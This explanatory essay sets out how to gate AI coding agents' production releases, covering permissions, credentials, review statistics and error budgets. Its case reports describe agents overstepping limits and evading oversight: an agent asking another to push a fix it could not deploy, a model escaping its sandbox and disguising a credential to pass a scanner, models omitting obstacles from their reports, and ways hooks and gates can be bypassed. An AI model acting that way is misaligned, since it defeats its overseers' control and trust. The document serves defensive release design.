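If the online shop's agent can merge but not deploy, a faulty discount fix stays on the main branch, where a later test or a person can still stop it. If the agent can deploy but not merge, it can release only code that has already passed the merge rules, but it could still do so at a bad time or reinstall an old version with a known flaw. An agent that can only change the gate can't release anything itself, but it can remove the release conditions for every agent that can. The gate doesn't limit an agent with all three permissions, because that agent can remove the conditions for itself.

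Permissions that look separate can overlap. If every merge deploys automatically, permission to merge includes permission to deploy. If the repository holds the pipeline's rules, an agent that can merge changes to any file can also change those rules. Administrator accounts often have permission to merge, deploy and change the rules, and agents at Bashi AI used an administrator account to turn off branch protection before merging.

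### The AWS incident from both sides

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending stopped working in one region for 13 hours. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that the engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

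Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval before making the changes, but in this case they didn't. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, describing "an extremely limited event" that affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions. The company said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role with broader permissions than it should have had, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon then added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access".

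Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the earlier outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute seems to be about which part of the company it affected.

The accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. An agent could have deleted the environment because its operator's role was too broad and nobody else had to approve the action. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't mention the 13 hours, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

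Amazon's explanation that the role was too broad accounts for why Kiro could make the change, but not why it went ahead. Amazon told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. Presumably the engineer either approved the action when asked or had configured Kiro not to ask. In either case, only the engineer who had given Kiro the task could have stopped it.

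The newspaper's account supports a condition that blocks an agent's production change until a second person approves it. Amazon's account supports checking the role first and blocking the change if the role allows more than the task needs. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion under either account, without depending on a reviewer to notice the danger. But some tasks require permission to delete, and for those the second person's approval is the main safeguard, so an owner should adopt both conditions.

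Amazon attributed the problem to a misconfigured role, but it also introduced peer review. This suggests the role was not the whole problem, since correcting it would otherwise have been enough. Amazon could reasonably answer that a second person protects against the next misconfigured role.

The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. "Production access" is also ambiguous. If a colleague reviews an engineer's request for access once, an agent could then use that access for a month without anyone reviewing its commands, including one that deletes an environment. An owner who copies the rule should say whether a person must approve the access or each action taken with it.

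### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon's retail business had outages in March 2026. According to a Financial Times report republished by Ars Technica (2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported the sign-off rule as settled.

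*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the reported requirement and Amazon's denial that it introduced one. The company says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other details suggest Amazon did plan some extra scrutiny. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Roytburg also cites the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing document before the meeting. Amazon may never have enforced the rule Treadwell announced, or may have chosen a narrower one. Either way, an owner shouldn't cite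 senior sign-off as Amazon's established practice. The peer review that AWS added after the December event is better supported, because Amazon announced it itself.

A sign-off rule for "AI-assisted" changes would also be hard to apply because someone has to know which changes qualify. At Bashi AI, most of the pull requests that agents opened weren't labeled as agent-made. The retail incident is a borderline case, since a person acted on an AI tool's advice. Amazon says its systems let this person's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. A limit on what any one account can change would have helped whether or not the change counted as AI-assisted, so it makes sense to base the strictest conditions on the action and the system it affects.

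### What an agent can get from other agents

An agent with a narrow role has more authority than the role describes if other agents will act on its requests. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates alerts and has permission only to read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels. It sometimes writes the code for a fix, but it can't deploy that code.

After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack, the company's chat service, to contact another instance of Claude that could write code, and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company should limit access and actions instead of relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do.

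The gate worked because it applied to the change, no matter who asked for it. A rule that only barred the first agent from deploying would not have covered the request, since that agent never tried to deploy. Clinton doesn't say how often agents have made such requests. A company without a gate at that point might not have noticed this one.

The permission to post messages looked harmless, but it gave the agent a possible route to production. Security engineers call this kind of problem a "confused deputy", in which a program with more authority acts for one with less. An owner can look for such routes in three steps:

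1. List what each agent can do directly.
2. For each agent, list the others that act on what it writes, including in chat messages, tickets, comments and shared files.
3. Add those agents' permissions to its own, and repeat until the list stops growing.

Suppose the shop has one agent that reads logs and posts in chat, another that writes and merges small fixes on request, and a third that deploys whatever is on the main branch. None of them alone can turn something in the logs into a production change, but the first can do it by asking the second for a fix, which the third then deploys. If customers can type delivery notes that end up in the logs, a customer could also change production by writing a note that tells the first agent to request a harmful change.

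A human decision anywhere along that route would break it, as it did at Anthropic. The owner can also require the gate to check the permissions of the agent that made the original request, so that passing a request along never adds authority. This needs a reliable record of which agent asked first, and the agents shouldn't be able to edit that record. The check also makes the agents less useful, because an agent that finds a fault at night may have to wait for a person before anyone fixes it.

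Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other. Clinton recommends that agents use the same channels as people. The company sends every tool call and every message between agents to its security monitoring system. Monitoring can reveal a new route, but an alert may come too late if the second agent needs only a few seconds to act.

### Where to enforce a block

An owner can tell an agent not to deploy, or make it unable to deploy. The owner can also put a block at several places between these extremes, and someone can switch off each block.

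| Where the block is | Who can switch it off | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Anyone who can edit the instructions | An agent that doesn't follow it |
| Hook in a project's settings | An engineer, on their own machine | Another harness, or a request sent directly to the production system |
| Hook in centrally managed settings | The platform or IT administrator | The same routes, or a change to the session's environment |
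| Branch rule | A repository administrator | A production credential, which doesn't need a merge |
| Deployment environment | A repository administrator | A production credential stored somewhere else |
| Cloud permission | Anyone who can edit the cloud roles | Another credential with a broader role |

Hooks need the most care because they run on the same machine as the agent. Anthropic says an engineer can switch off a project's hooks by changing one setting in a local file. An agent that can edit that file could presumably do the same. Engineers can't use their own settings to switch off a hook in managed settings, but they can still make it allow a production release by changing the environment in which its script runs.

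Delivery of managed settings can also fail. A company can send them from Anthropic's admin console or install them with its own device-management software, which is harder to bypass. By default, Claude Code checks the console first and uses the first source that contains any policy. If an administrator sets one unrelated policy in the console, Claude Code can ignore the installed settings, including their release hook, without warning.

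Anthropic's example hook identifies each environment by the name of its deployment server. Whoever adds the server chooses that name, so a server named "deploy-dev" could point at production. Anthropic therefore advises that the production server check the change ticket too, which also covers requests that never pass through the hook.

GitHub's deployment environments don't depend on the developer's machine, but the owner has to choose the right options. A required reviewer can start a deployment and approve it alone unless the owner turns on the ban on self-approval introduced in GitHub's *Actions* (2023). The owner can also stop administrators from bypassing an environment's rules, though an administrator can presumably reverse that choice.

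According to GitHub's documentation, a deployment reviewer needs only read access to the repository. If the owner lists a team as the reviewer, an agent using any team member's login could approve a deployment, so the owner should check every account in the team. Small companies may not have this approval step, because GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories, according to its *Reviewing deployments* page.

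Cloud permissions are the strongest of these blocks against an agent that looks for a workaround, because they apply whichever tool sends the request. They don't test the quality of a change, so an agent with permission to release the discount code can release a bad version of it. They also fail when someone sets them wrongly, as Amazon says happened in December.

The earlier blocks are still useful. A cloud service may return only "access denied", and the agent may then look for a different credential. A hook can return the reason for the block and explain how to ask for approval, as Anthropic recommends. But the owner shouldn't count a block as a release gate if the agent, or any account it can use, can switch that block off. Several blocks give little more protection than one if the same administrator login controls them all.

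### Credentials that expire

Many companies give automated tools a permanent key with broad permissions, because it rarely causes an interruption. A short-lived, single-purpose credential works differently:

1. The agent asks to do a particular thing, such as releasing one revision of the checkout service.
2. A person or a fixed rule approves the request.
3. A separate service issues a key that allows only this action on this system.
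4. The pipeline uses the key, which then stops working after a set time, such as 15 minutes.

If the shop releases five times a day, its keys are valid for at most 75 minutes in total, or about 5% of the day. An agent that finds an old key in a file the next morning can't use it.

A short key lifetime doesn't protect against an agent that misuses a key it has just received. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute limit would have made no difference if the agent had been given a fresh token with the same permissions. A key's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. In 2025, someone put malicious instructions for an AI model into Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. According to TechTarget, AWS blamed "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build settings.

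GitHub's deployment environments provide part of this arrangement, but an approved job can read every secret in its environment, according to GitHub. If the shop keeps its release key and its database administrator's key in the same environment, approving a job that releases a discount fix gives that job both keys. The owner can avoid this by creating separate environments for releases and database work.

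The owner also has to remove the keys that agents can already reach. Anthropic's sample settings stop sandboxed commands from reading two common credential locations and hide one named GitHub token. These settings protect only what they list, so a key stored elsewhere under another name may stay readable. The sandbox covers only the shell commands that Claude runs, not hooks or tool servers on the same machine.

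The agent's permissions are worth testing. Someone can use its account in a staging environment with identical roles to attempt several actions it shouldn't be able to take, such as deleting a database, changing a reviewer list or switching off a backup. Every attempt should fail. A test like this might have revealed the "broader permissions than expected" that Amazon reported.

Narrow credentials take work to manage. A company with 20 services, three environments and three actions (release, rollback and status) has 180 combinations to define, though it can generate most of them from a template. If a role is too narrow, a legitimate release fails, and an engineer may respond by allowing every action. A key that expires during a long database migration can leave it half finished, so the owner should set each key's duration from measured running times, plus a margin.

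If the service that issues keys fails, both releases and rollbacks stop. The team therefore needs an emergency credential for people that agents can't access, with an alert whenever someone uses it.

Approvals also take time. If agents make 40 requests a day and a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes more than three hours. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for requiring peer review while laying off thousands of the people who could do it. Roytburg puts the cuts at about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, though that doesn't show that AWS lacks reviewers. Anthropic suggests measuring how long releases wait at each gate. If the wait grows, the owner can let a fixed rule approve routine requests and have people review deletions, payments and changes to the gate.

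### When missing authorization should block a release

**Block any production change by an agent unless a current authorization names the agent, the system, the action, the duration and the accountable person, and the production system refuses anything outside those limits.**

An authorization can cover one release or a class of releases, such as spelling corrections for the next three months. It should cover requests from other agents only if it explicitly includes them. Changing the gate requires a separate authorization, and the agent whose changes must pass that gate shouldn't receive it.

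The accountable person must understand what the permission allows, be able to withdraw it and be reachable while it lasts, or have named a deputy who is. For the shop's discount fix, the authorization could look like this:

| What it names | Entry for the discount fix | What the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The shop's release agent, using its own account | The same request from any other agent |
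| System | The checkout service in production | Any request to the order database |
| Action | Install one named revision, or return to the version before it | Other revisions, deletions and changes to the gate |
| Duration | One hour on Tuesday for the release, and until Friday for a rollback | A second attempt at the release on Wednesday |
| Accountable person | The checkout team's release manager | Any release after the manager withdraws the permission |

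## When an agent may be given release authority, and when it loses it

The authorization for the discount fix covers one release. Before authorizing a whole class of changes, such as small pricing fixes, an owner should review the agent's record with such changes. The owner needs to know how long the record must be and what would make it out of date.

### PagerDuty's fifty groups

*Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026), from the incident-management software company PagerDuty, describes a scheme for classifying changes. PagerDuty's engineers analyzed a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months and derived ten categories of work, ranging from lower-risk documentation and configuration changes to higher-risk new features and schema migrations. Each change also gets one of five impact tiers, based on how far it reaches and how easily the team could undo it, so there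 are 50 groups in all. A tier-five change might affect a single file, while a tier-one change might span several services.

A language model classifies each piece of work twice. The first label is based on the ticket and the agent's plan, so the team can add oversight to risky work before the agent writes any code. Once the pull request is open, the model confirms or corrects that label based on the finished change. This second check should catch a task that has grown, such as a discount fix that turns out to need a schema migration.

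For each group, PagerDuty tracks the "changeless approval rate", the share of the agent's pull requests that a person approved without asking for revisions. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval once it has enough examples and its rate is above the group's threshold. PagerDuty doesn't publish the thresholds or how many examples are enough. Any work without an explicit policy still goes to a person. In July 2026, the system was labeling real work and collecting evidence, but wasn't yet making merge decisions.

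PagerDuty acknowledges that an approval without changes can mean excellent work or a reviewer who barely looked. Careless reviewing biases the rate of such approvals upward. If 5% of an agent's changes are defective and reviewers ask for revisions only when they find a defect, the rate is 95% when they find every defect and 100% when they find none.

| Share of defects reviewers catch | Changeless approval rate | Share of approved changes that are defective |
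|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 75% | 96.25% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 98.75% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 100% | 5% |

At a 98% threshold, the agent would qualify with careless reviewers but not with careful ones. The rate is therefore useful only if the team has also measured how many planted defects its reviewers catch.

The main difficulty comes after the team grants authority. Once a group of changes merges automatically, people no longer approve or refuse those changes, so the team stops collecting the kind of evidence that justified its decision. The agent's approval rate then can't fall, even if the agent gets worse.

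PagerDuty expects to rely instead on reverts, follow-up fixes, failed deployments, rollbacks and incidents, and plans to have people review a sample of the automatic merges. It also suggests occasionally returning a group to full human review. This would test whether its early users, who are enthusiasts, judged the agent generously.

Reverts and incidents arrive late and miss silent defects. If people review a sample of changes, the team gets the same kind of verdict as before, but slowly. A group with ten changes a week, one in ten of them reviewed, gets 52 verdicts a year. It would be better to hold the sampled changes for review before they merge, so the reviewer can still stop a bad one. Software should pick the sample at random, so that authors can't send only their doubtful changes to a person, as they could at Vercel.

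### How much a clean record proves

PagerDuty's rule needs a number for "enough examples". Suppose each of an agent's changes fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* changes all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

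The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 changes without a failure, an owner can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

| Highest failure rate the owner will accept | Clean changes needed | Time at 50 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Just over a week |
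| 1% | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Just over a year |
| 0.02% (one in 5,000) | 14,978 | Nearly 6 years |

The last row is the rate of seriously harmful changes in the earlier examples. Few teams could establish a rate that low from a clean record, so most need other protection against rare disasters.

Dividing the work into groups multiplies the evidence required. To hold each of 50 groups to a 1% failure rate, a team needs 50 × 299, or 14,950, clean changes, spread evenly. A group that gets one change a week would take almost six years to qualify. Large schema migrations are probably both rare and dangerous, so people should keep release authority over them. Some groups will also qualify by luck. If all 50 had a true failure rate of 1%, we would expect two or three to have a clean record after 299 changes.

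PagerDuty allows one rule to cover several groups, which reduces the evidence needed but can hide a group that performs badly. Vercel pooled six kinds of change under its LOW label and had no reverts in 671 unreviewed merges, which puts the upper bound on the revert rate at about 0.45%. Vercel gives 0.6% because it uses a more cautious formula, but both figures are below its safety limit of 1%. If only 60 of those changes were refactors, however, the bound for refactors alone would be about 5%.

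The record also doesn't establish that skipping review was harmless, because the difference in reverts could easily be luck. At the 0.39% revert rate of the LOW changes that people reviewed, we would expect about 2.6 reverts among the 671, and we would see none about 7% of the time. That calculation treats 0.39% as exact, though it rests on two reverts. If both groups had the same true rate, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

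A failure doesn't have to disqualify an agent, but the team must count it. With one failure, the agent needs 473 changes to stay within a 1% limit. If the team instead restarted the count after each failure and waited for 299 clean changes in a row, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would eventually qualify, after about 1,900 changes on average.

### When the record stops applying

The bound holds only if the failures are independent, the team notices them and the future resembles the past. All three conditions can fail in ordinary work:

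- An agent may apply one edit to ten services. If 299 clean changes came from 30 such tasks, they are closer to 30 observations, and the bound is nearly 10%.
- If the team notices only half of all failures, 299 changes with no known failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.
- A change merged yesterday has had little time to fail, which is a good reason for a waiting period like Meta's 60 days.

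A new model breaks the last condition because the old record belongs to a different system. A changed harness can also break it. If the shop gives its agent a database tool, the agent can now fail in ways that none of its 299 changes tested. An owner should also pin the model's version, because otherwise the provider could replace the model partway through the count.

At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, the model would probably change before the count was complete. The company's "autobot" writes code from a ticket with nobody supervising the session, and people review the result. It had 70 merges in the four full weeks of June 2026, and at that pace 299 would take about 17 weeks. Between February and June, Honeycomb's engineers moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and then 4.8, each replacing the last within about a month of its release.

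People can change how they work when the model changes. After Opus 4.6 arrived in February, the number of engineers using Claude Code each month stayed almost flat, but average sessions per user rose from 21 in January to 70 in March. Honeycomb says engineers stopped checking each step and began delegating. A record from January would therefore describe an older model under closer supervision, possibly doing easier tasks.

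### Incidents per change and incidents in total

An agent can stay within its failure limit while service gets worse for the company's customers. Honeycomb's incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

| Period | Incidents per quarter | Incidents, relative to 2024 | Merges, relative to baseline | Incidents per merge, relative to baseline |
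|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 | About 2.5 | About 0.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 | About 2.5 | About 1.1 |

In the first quarter, each merge was about 30% less likely to be followed by an incident, but customers still had 73% more incidents. Honeycomb's conclusion that incidents grew in line with changes is fair as an average over the two quarters, but incidents rose by two-thirds from the first to the second while merges stayed roughly flat. A difference that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if incidents were independent. Honeycomb had no automatic approval in this period, so these figures don't show what happens when human review is removed.

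Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from March 2026 in which incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, and adds that disciplined teams fared no better. Honeycomb, by contrast, argues that AI amplifies whatever practices a company already has. One company's history can't settle this, but an owner shouldn't assume that good engineering habits will keep the incident rate steady.

Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* explains how the company limits the damage from each failure. It deploys every hour, so a bad change reaches everyone but usually lasts less than an hour. Honeycomb releases about 70 changes on a typical workday and reverts one to three of them, or 1.4% to 4.3%. A 1% limit would therefore hold an agent to a stricter standard than Honeycomb's engineers and tools meet together.

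### Error budgets

An error budget limits total harm instead of harm per change. Google's reliability engineers popularized the idea. The owner sets a service-level objective, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. The team can keep releasing until failures use up the budget. It then stops all releases except fixes until enough old failures drop out of the 30-day window.

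The shop handles about 2.6 billion requests in 30 days, so its budget is about 2.6 million failed requests. The earlier fault, which broke one request in five for seven minutes, would use 84,000 of them after a full release. If the shop triples its releases and the same share of them fail, it will use its budget three times as fast. The rule then stops releases even though the agent is no worse.

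An owner can reserve part of the budget for the agent. If the agent may use a quarter, or 648,000 failed requests, that covers seven such faults a month. At 400 changes a week, or about 1,700 a month, the owner can accept a failure rate of about 0.4%. Showing that the agent meets that rate takes roughly 730 changes without a failure. PagerDuty likewise says that teams should base each approval threshold on a reliability target and revisit the threshold when the target changes.

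With a 1% canary, the same fault would cause only 840 failed requests, and the agent's share would cover hundreds of such faults. Good containment therefore lets an owner grant authority on a shorter record, but this applies only to faults that the canary catches.

An error budget misses some kinds of harm. A request that returns a page with the wrong price counts as successful, and so might one that shows a customer's address to a stranger. The budget also falls when a cloud provider fails, which isn't the agent's fault. Honeycomb suggests tagging running code with the pull request and agent session that produced it, which would make it easier to tell which failures the agent caused.

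### What OpenAI did when its agents exceeded their limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company faced the same decisions during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to open a pull request on GitHub. The model therefore spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another task, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and said that it was doing so.

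OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behavior, so it paused access to the model. It then made four changes:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look acceptable separately can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.
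4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed as low-severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model could reach on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. The owner of a production server might judge that command more severely. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after access resumed, but it doesn't say how many sessions that covers, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on the rate.

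Stopping an agent can take longer than noticing the problem. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. An agent merging 1,000 changes a day would merge about 100 in that time.

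OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

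Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after an earlier pause in August, OpenAI checked workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and also reduced standing privileges. An owner can likewise restore an agent's authority one class of changes at a time.

### A newer model can be a worse agent

OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and Codex. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also failed in some tests to disclose accurately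 what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

A team that judged GPT-6.1 Astra only by completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Persistence helps an agent finish a difficult fix, but it can also lead the agent to proceed without a required permission, so the owner needs to test task completion and respect for permissions separately.

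OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Before expanding the new model's internal use in Codex, OpenAI tested its behavior and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

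OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI released it anyway, though it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work. The reporting problem may be smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, but an owner shouldn't give a model authority to release software just because its developer released the model.

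GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when someone was testing it. If it behaves better during tests, a clean test record will overstate how well it behaves in production.

Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulation. The two may have tested different situations. OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

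### Requalifying a changed agent

A team can't wait 17 weeks after every update, but it can replay old tasks with the new version in an isolated environment, including the ones that earlier versions got wrong. If the new version fails on 3% of such tasks, it has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of completing 299 of them without a failure. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behavior, so the team should replay each past failure several times.

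Replays reveal only failures that a test or reviewer can recognize, and they don't show how changes behave with real traffic. So a new model that passes its replays should still work under human approval for a while. The team can then let a random share of the model's low-risk changes merge automatically, much like a canary release, and raise that share as the new record grows. A successful replay may be enough for a small harness fix that doesn't affect the agent's tools, instructions or permissions.

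PagerDuty wants engineering leaders, not an automatic rule, to decide when to withdraw an agent's release authority, because the signals are imperfect. That makes sense for restoring authority but less for suspending it. A mistaken suspension leads to some extra reviews, while delaying a justified one lets the agent keep releasing. Software should therefore suspend the authority as soon as the agent reaches a preset limit, and a person should decide whether to restore it.

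### Conditions for granting, narrowing and withdrawing authority

**Block an agent from releasing any class of changes without human approval until its current model, harness and permissions have a record on that class that meets a limit the owner set in advance.**

Before granting authority, the owner should have:

- a failure limit based on the system's reliability target, and the number of changes needed to support it, both fixed before the count begins;
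- a count of every failure, including follow-up fixes, after a waiting period long enough for slow faults to appear;
- a separate test of whether the agent stops when it lacks permission;
- a random share of changes that will keep going to people, whose catch rate the team has measured with planted defects;
- a rehearsed way to stop the agent within minutes, and someone available to use it whenever the agent can release.

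| Event | What the agent loses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, tool, permission or set of standing instructions | Automatic release for every class it affects | Successful replays, then a new record under human approval |
| Failures in one class exceed the limit | Automatic release for that class | A fix for the cause and a new record |
| The agent's share of the error budget runs out | Automatic release for all classes on that service | A recovered budget and a named person's decision |
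| The sampled reviews stop or fall behind | Automatic release for the classes without current reviews | Completed reviews with acceptable results |
| A major launch or other sensitive period | Whatever the owner chooses to suspend | The end of the period |
| The agent exceeds its authorization or hides what it did, even if it causes no damage | All release authority and every production credential | An investigation, a new test based on the incident, and a return one class at a time |

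## A release policy applied to four changes

The table combines the six blocking conditions into one policy for the online shop. It lists the conditions on the agent's authority first, then those on each change. The policy is a synthesis that no organization has adopted as a standard, and nobody has tested how well the conditions work together.

| Condition | Evidence that satisfies it | Who supplies the evidence | Who may waive it | What happens when it is missing |
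|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent:** record on this class of change | Failures within the preset limit, for the current model, harness and permissions | The team that runs the pipeline, from release records and sampled reviews | Nobody | A person must approve each change |
| **Agent:** production authorization | A current grant naming the agent, system, action, duration and accountable person | The system's owner | Nobody, though the owner can issue a new grant | The production system refuses the request |
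| **Change:** tests | Every required check passed on the exact revision, under settings the agent couldn't alter | The pipeline | The owner, for one named check. In an emergency, the on-call engineer may postpone slow tests | The release stops |
| **Change:** rollback | A recent rehearsal and, if data is at risk, a restore test and a backup the agent can't reach | The operations team | A named person may accept an effect that the team can't undo, but nobody may waive the backup | The release stops |
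| **Change:** human review, if high-risk | Approval of the exact revision by someone who neither wrote nor requested it | The reviewer | In an emergency, the on-call engineer may postpone it | The release waits for a reviewer |
| **Change:** acceptance record | Proof the agent can't edit of who or what accepted the revision, and under which rules | The hosting platform and the ticket system | Nobody, though a person may write it by hand in an emergency | The team repeats the approval and the tests |

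### Order and waivers

The pipeline should check the agent's authority first, because an agent that can change the release rules could make any change pass.

Tests come before human review so that the reviewer can see the results. If a test fails, the agent has to write a new revision, so any earlier approval would be wasted. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011, last updated in 2019) uses the same order.

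Meeting one condition never makes up for missing another. If a change belongs to two classes, the stricter rules apply, so a styling change that also edits a payment file counts as a payment change.

A waiver should cover one condition for one revision and state who granted it, why they granted it and when it expires. Neither an agent nor the person who asked for the change should grant it. NIST similarly says that at least one authorized person independent of the requester should vet each change, unless written procedures exempt it. NIST also lets organizations approve some types of change in advance, as this policy does for classes in which the agent has qualified.

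Changing the policy needs more authority than waiving a condition once. At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must explicitly approve any change to the criteria for automatic approval or to the AI reviewer's instructions (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Ona treats a new AI model as a material change to the policy. If the shop keeps waiving the same condition, the owner should probably rewrite it.

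### Why missing evidence counts as a block

If a gate lets changes through when it can't read the evidence, an agent or attacker can get past it by deleting a record or breaking the script that reads it. An agent could also do this by accident. Anthropic's example gate for the insurer therefore blocks a release if its script times out, a program it depends on is missing, or nobody has written a rule for the release tool.

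This strictness delays some good changes. Suppose the shop's gate reads evidence from five services that fail independently and each work 99.5% of the time. All five work at once about 97.5% of the time (0.995⁵), so service failures delay about 10 of the shop's 400 weekly changes. If each delay lasts an hour, the delays total about ten hours a week.

If the gate instead released those ten changes untested, more defects would reach customers. Using the earlier figures, with 5% of changes defective and tests catching 80% of those, the increase would be about 20 defective changes a year. Most shops would probably accept the delay to avoid that.

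The gate should report "failed" and "unreadable" separately, because a failed test calls for new code, while an unreadable result means someone has to repair the gate. An engineer who can't tell which happened may conclude that the gate is broken and try to bypass it.

### The four changes

Suppose the shop's agent has qualified for styling changes and small features, and has a current authorization to release both. All four changes pass their tests, though the agent has edited the test settings for one of them. The table shows how the policy and supporters of each of the three approaches would treat each change.

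| Change | What blocks it under the policy | A person approves every release | A person approves high-risk changes | Machine review and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New color for price labels | Nothing | Blocked | Released | Released |
| Gift wrapping, with an edit to the test workflow | Tests and human review | Blocked | Blocked | Depends on how the team classifies the workflow |
| Migration that drops a column | Rollback and human review | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
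| Urgent payment fix at night | Agent's record, authorization and human review | Blocked until the on-call engineer approves | Blocked until the on-call engineer approves | Possibly released |

### A color change

The agent changes the shop's price labels from black to gray. Vercel uses a very similar change as its example of a low-risk change. Only people who want approval for every release would block it, and they would release it once a named person approved that revision.

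Even this change can go wrong. If the gray matches the background, customers can't see the prices. But a rollback would fix that in minutes and leave no damaged data, so the shop loses little by finding out after the release.

At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes after an AI agent began approving low-risk changes. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so the agent may not account for the whole drop.

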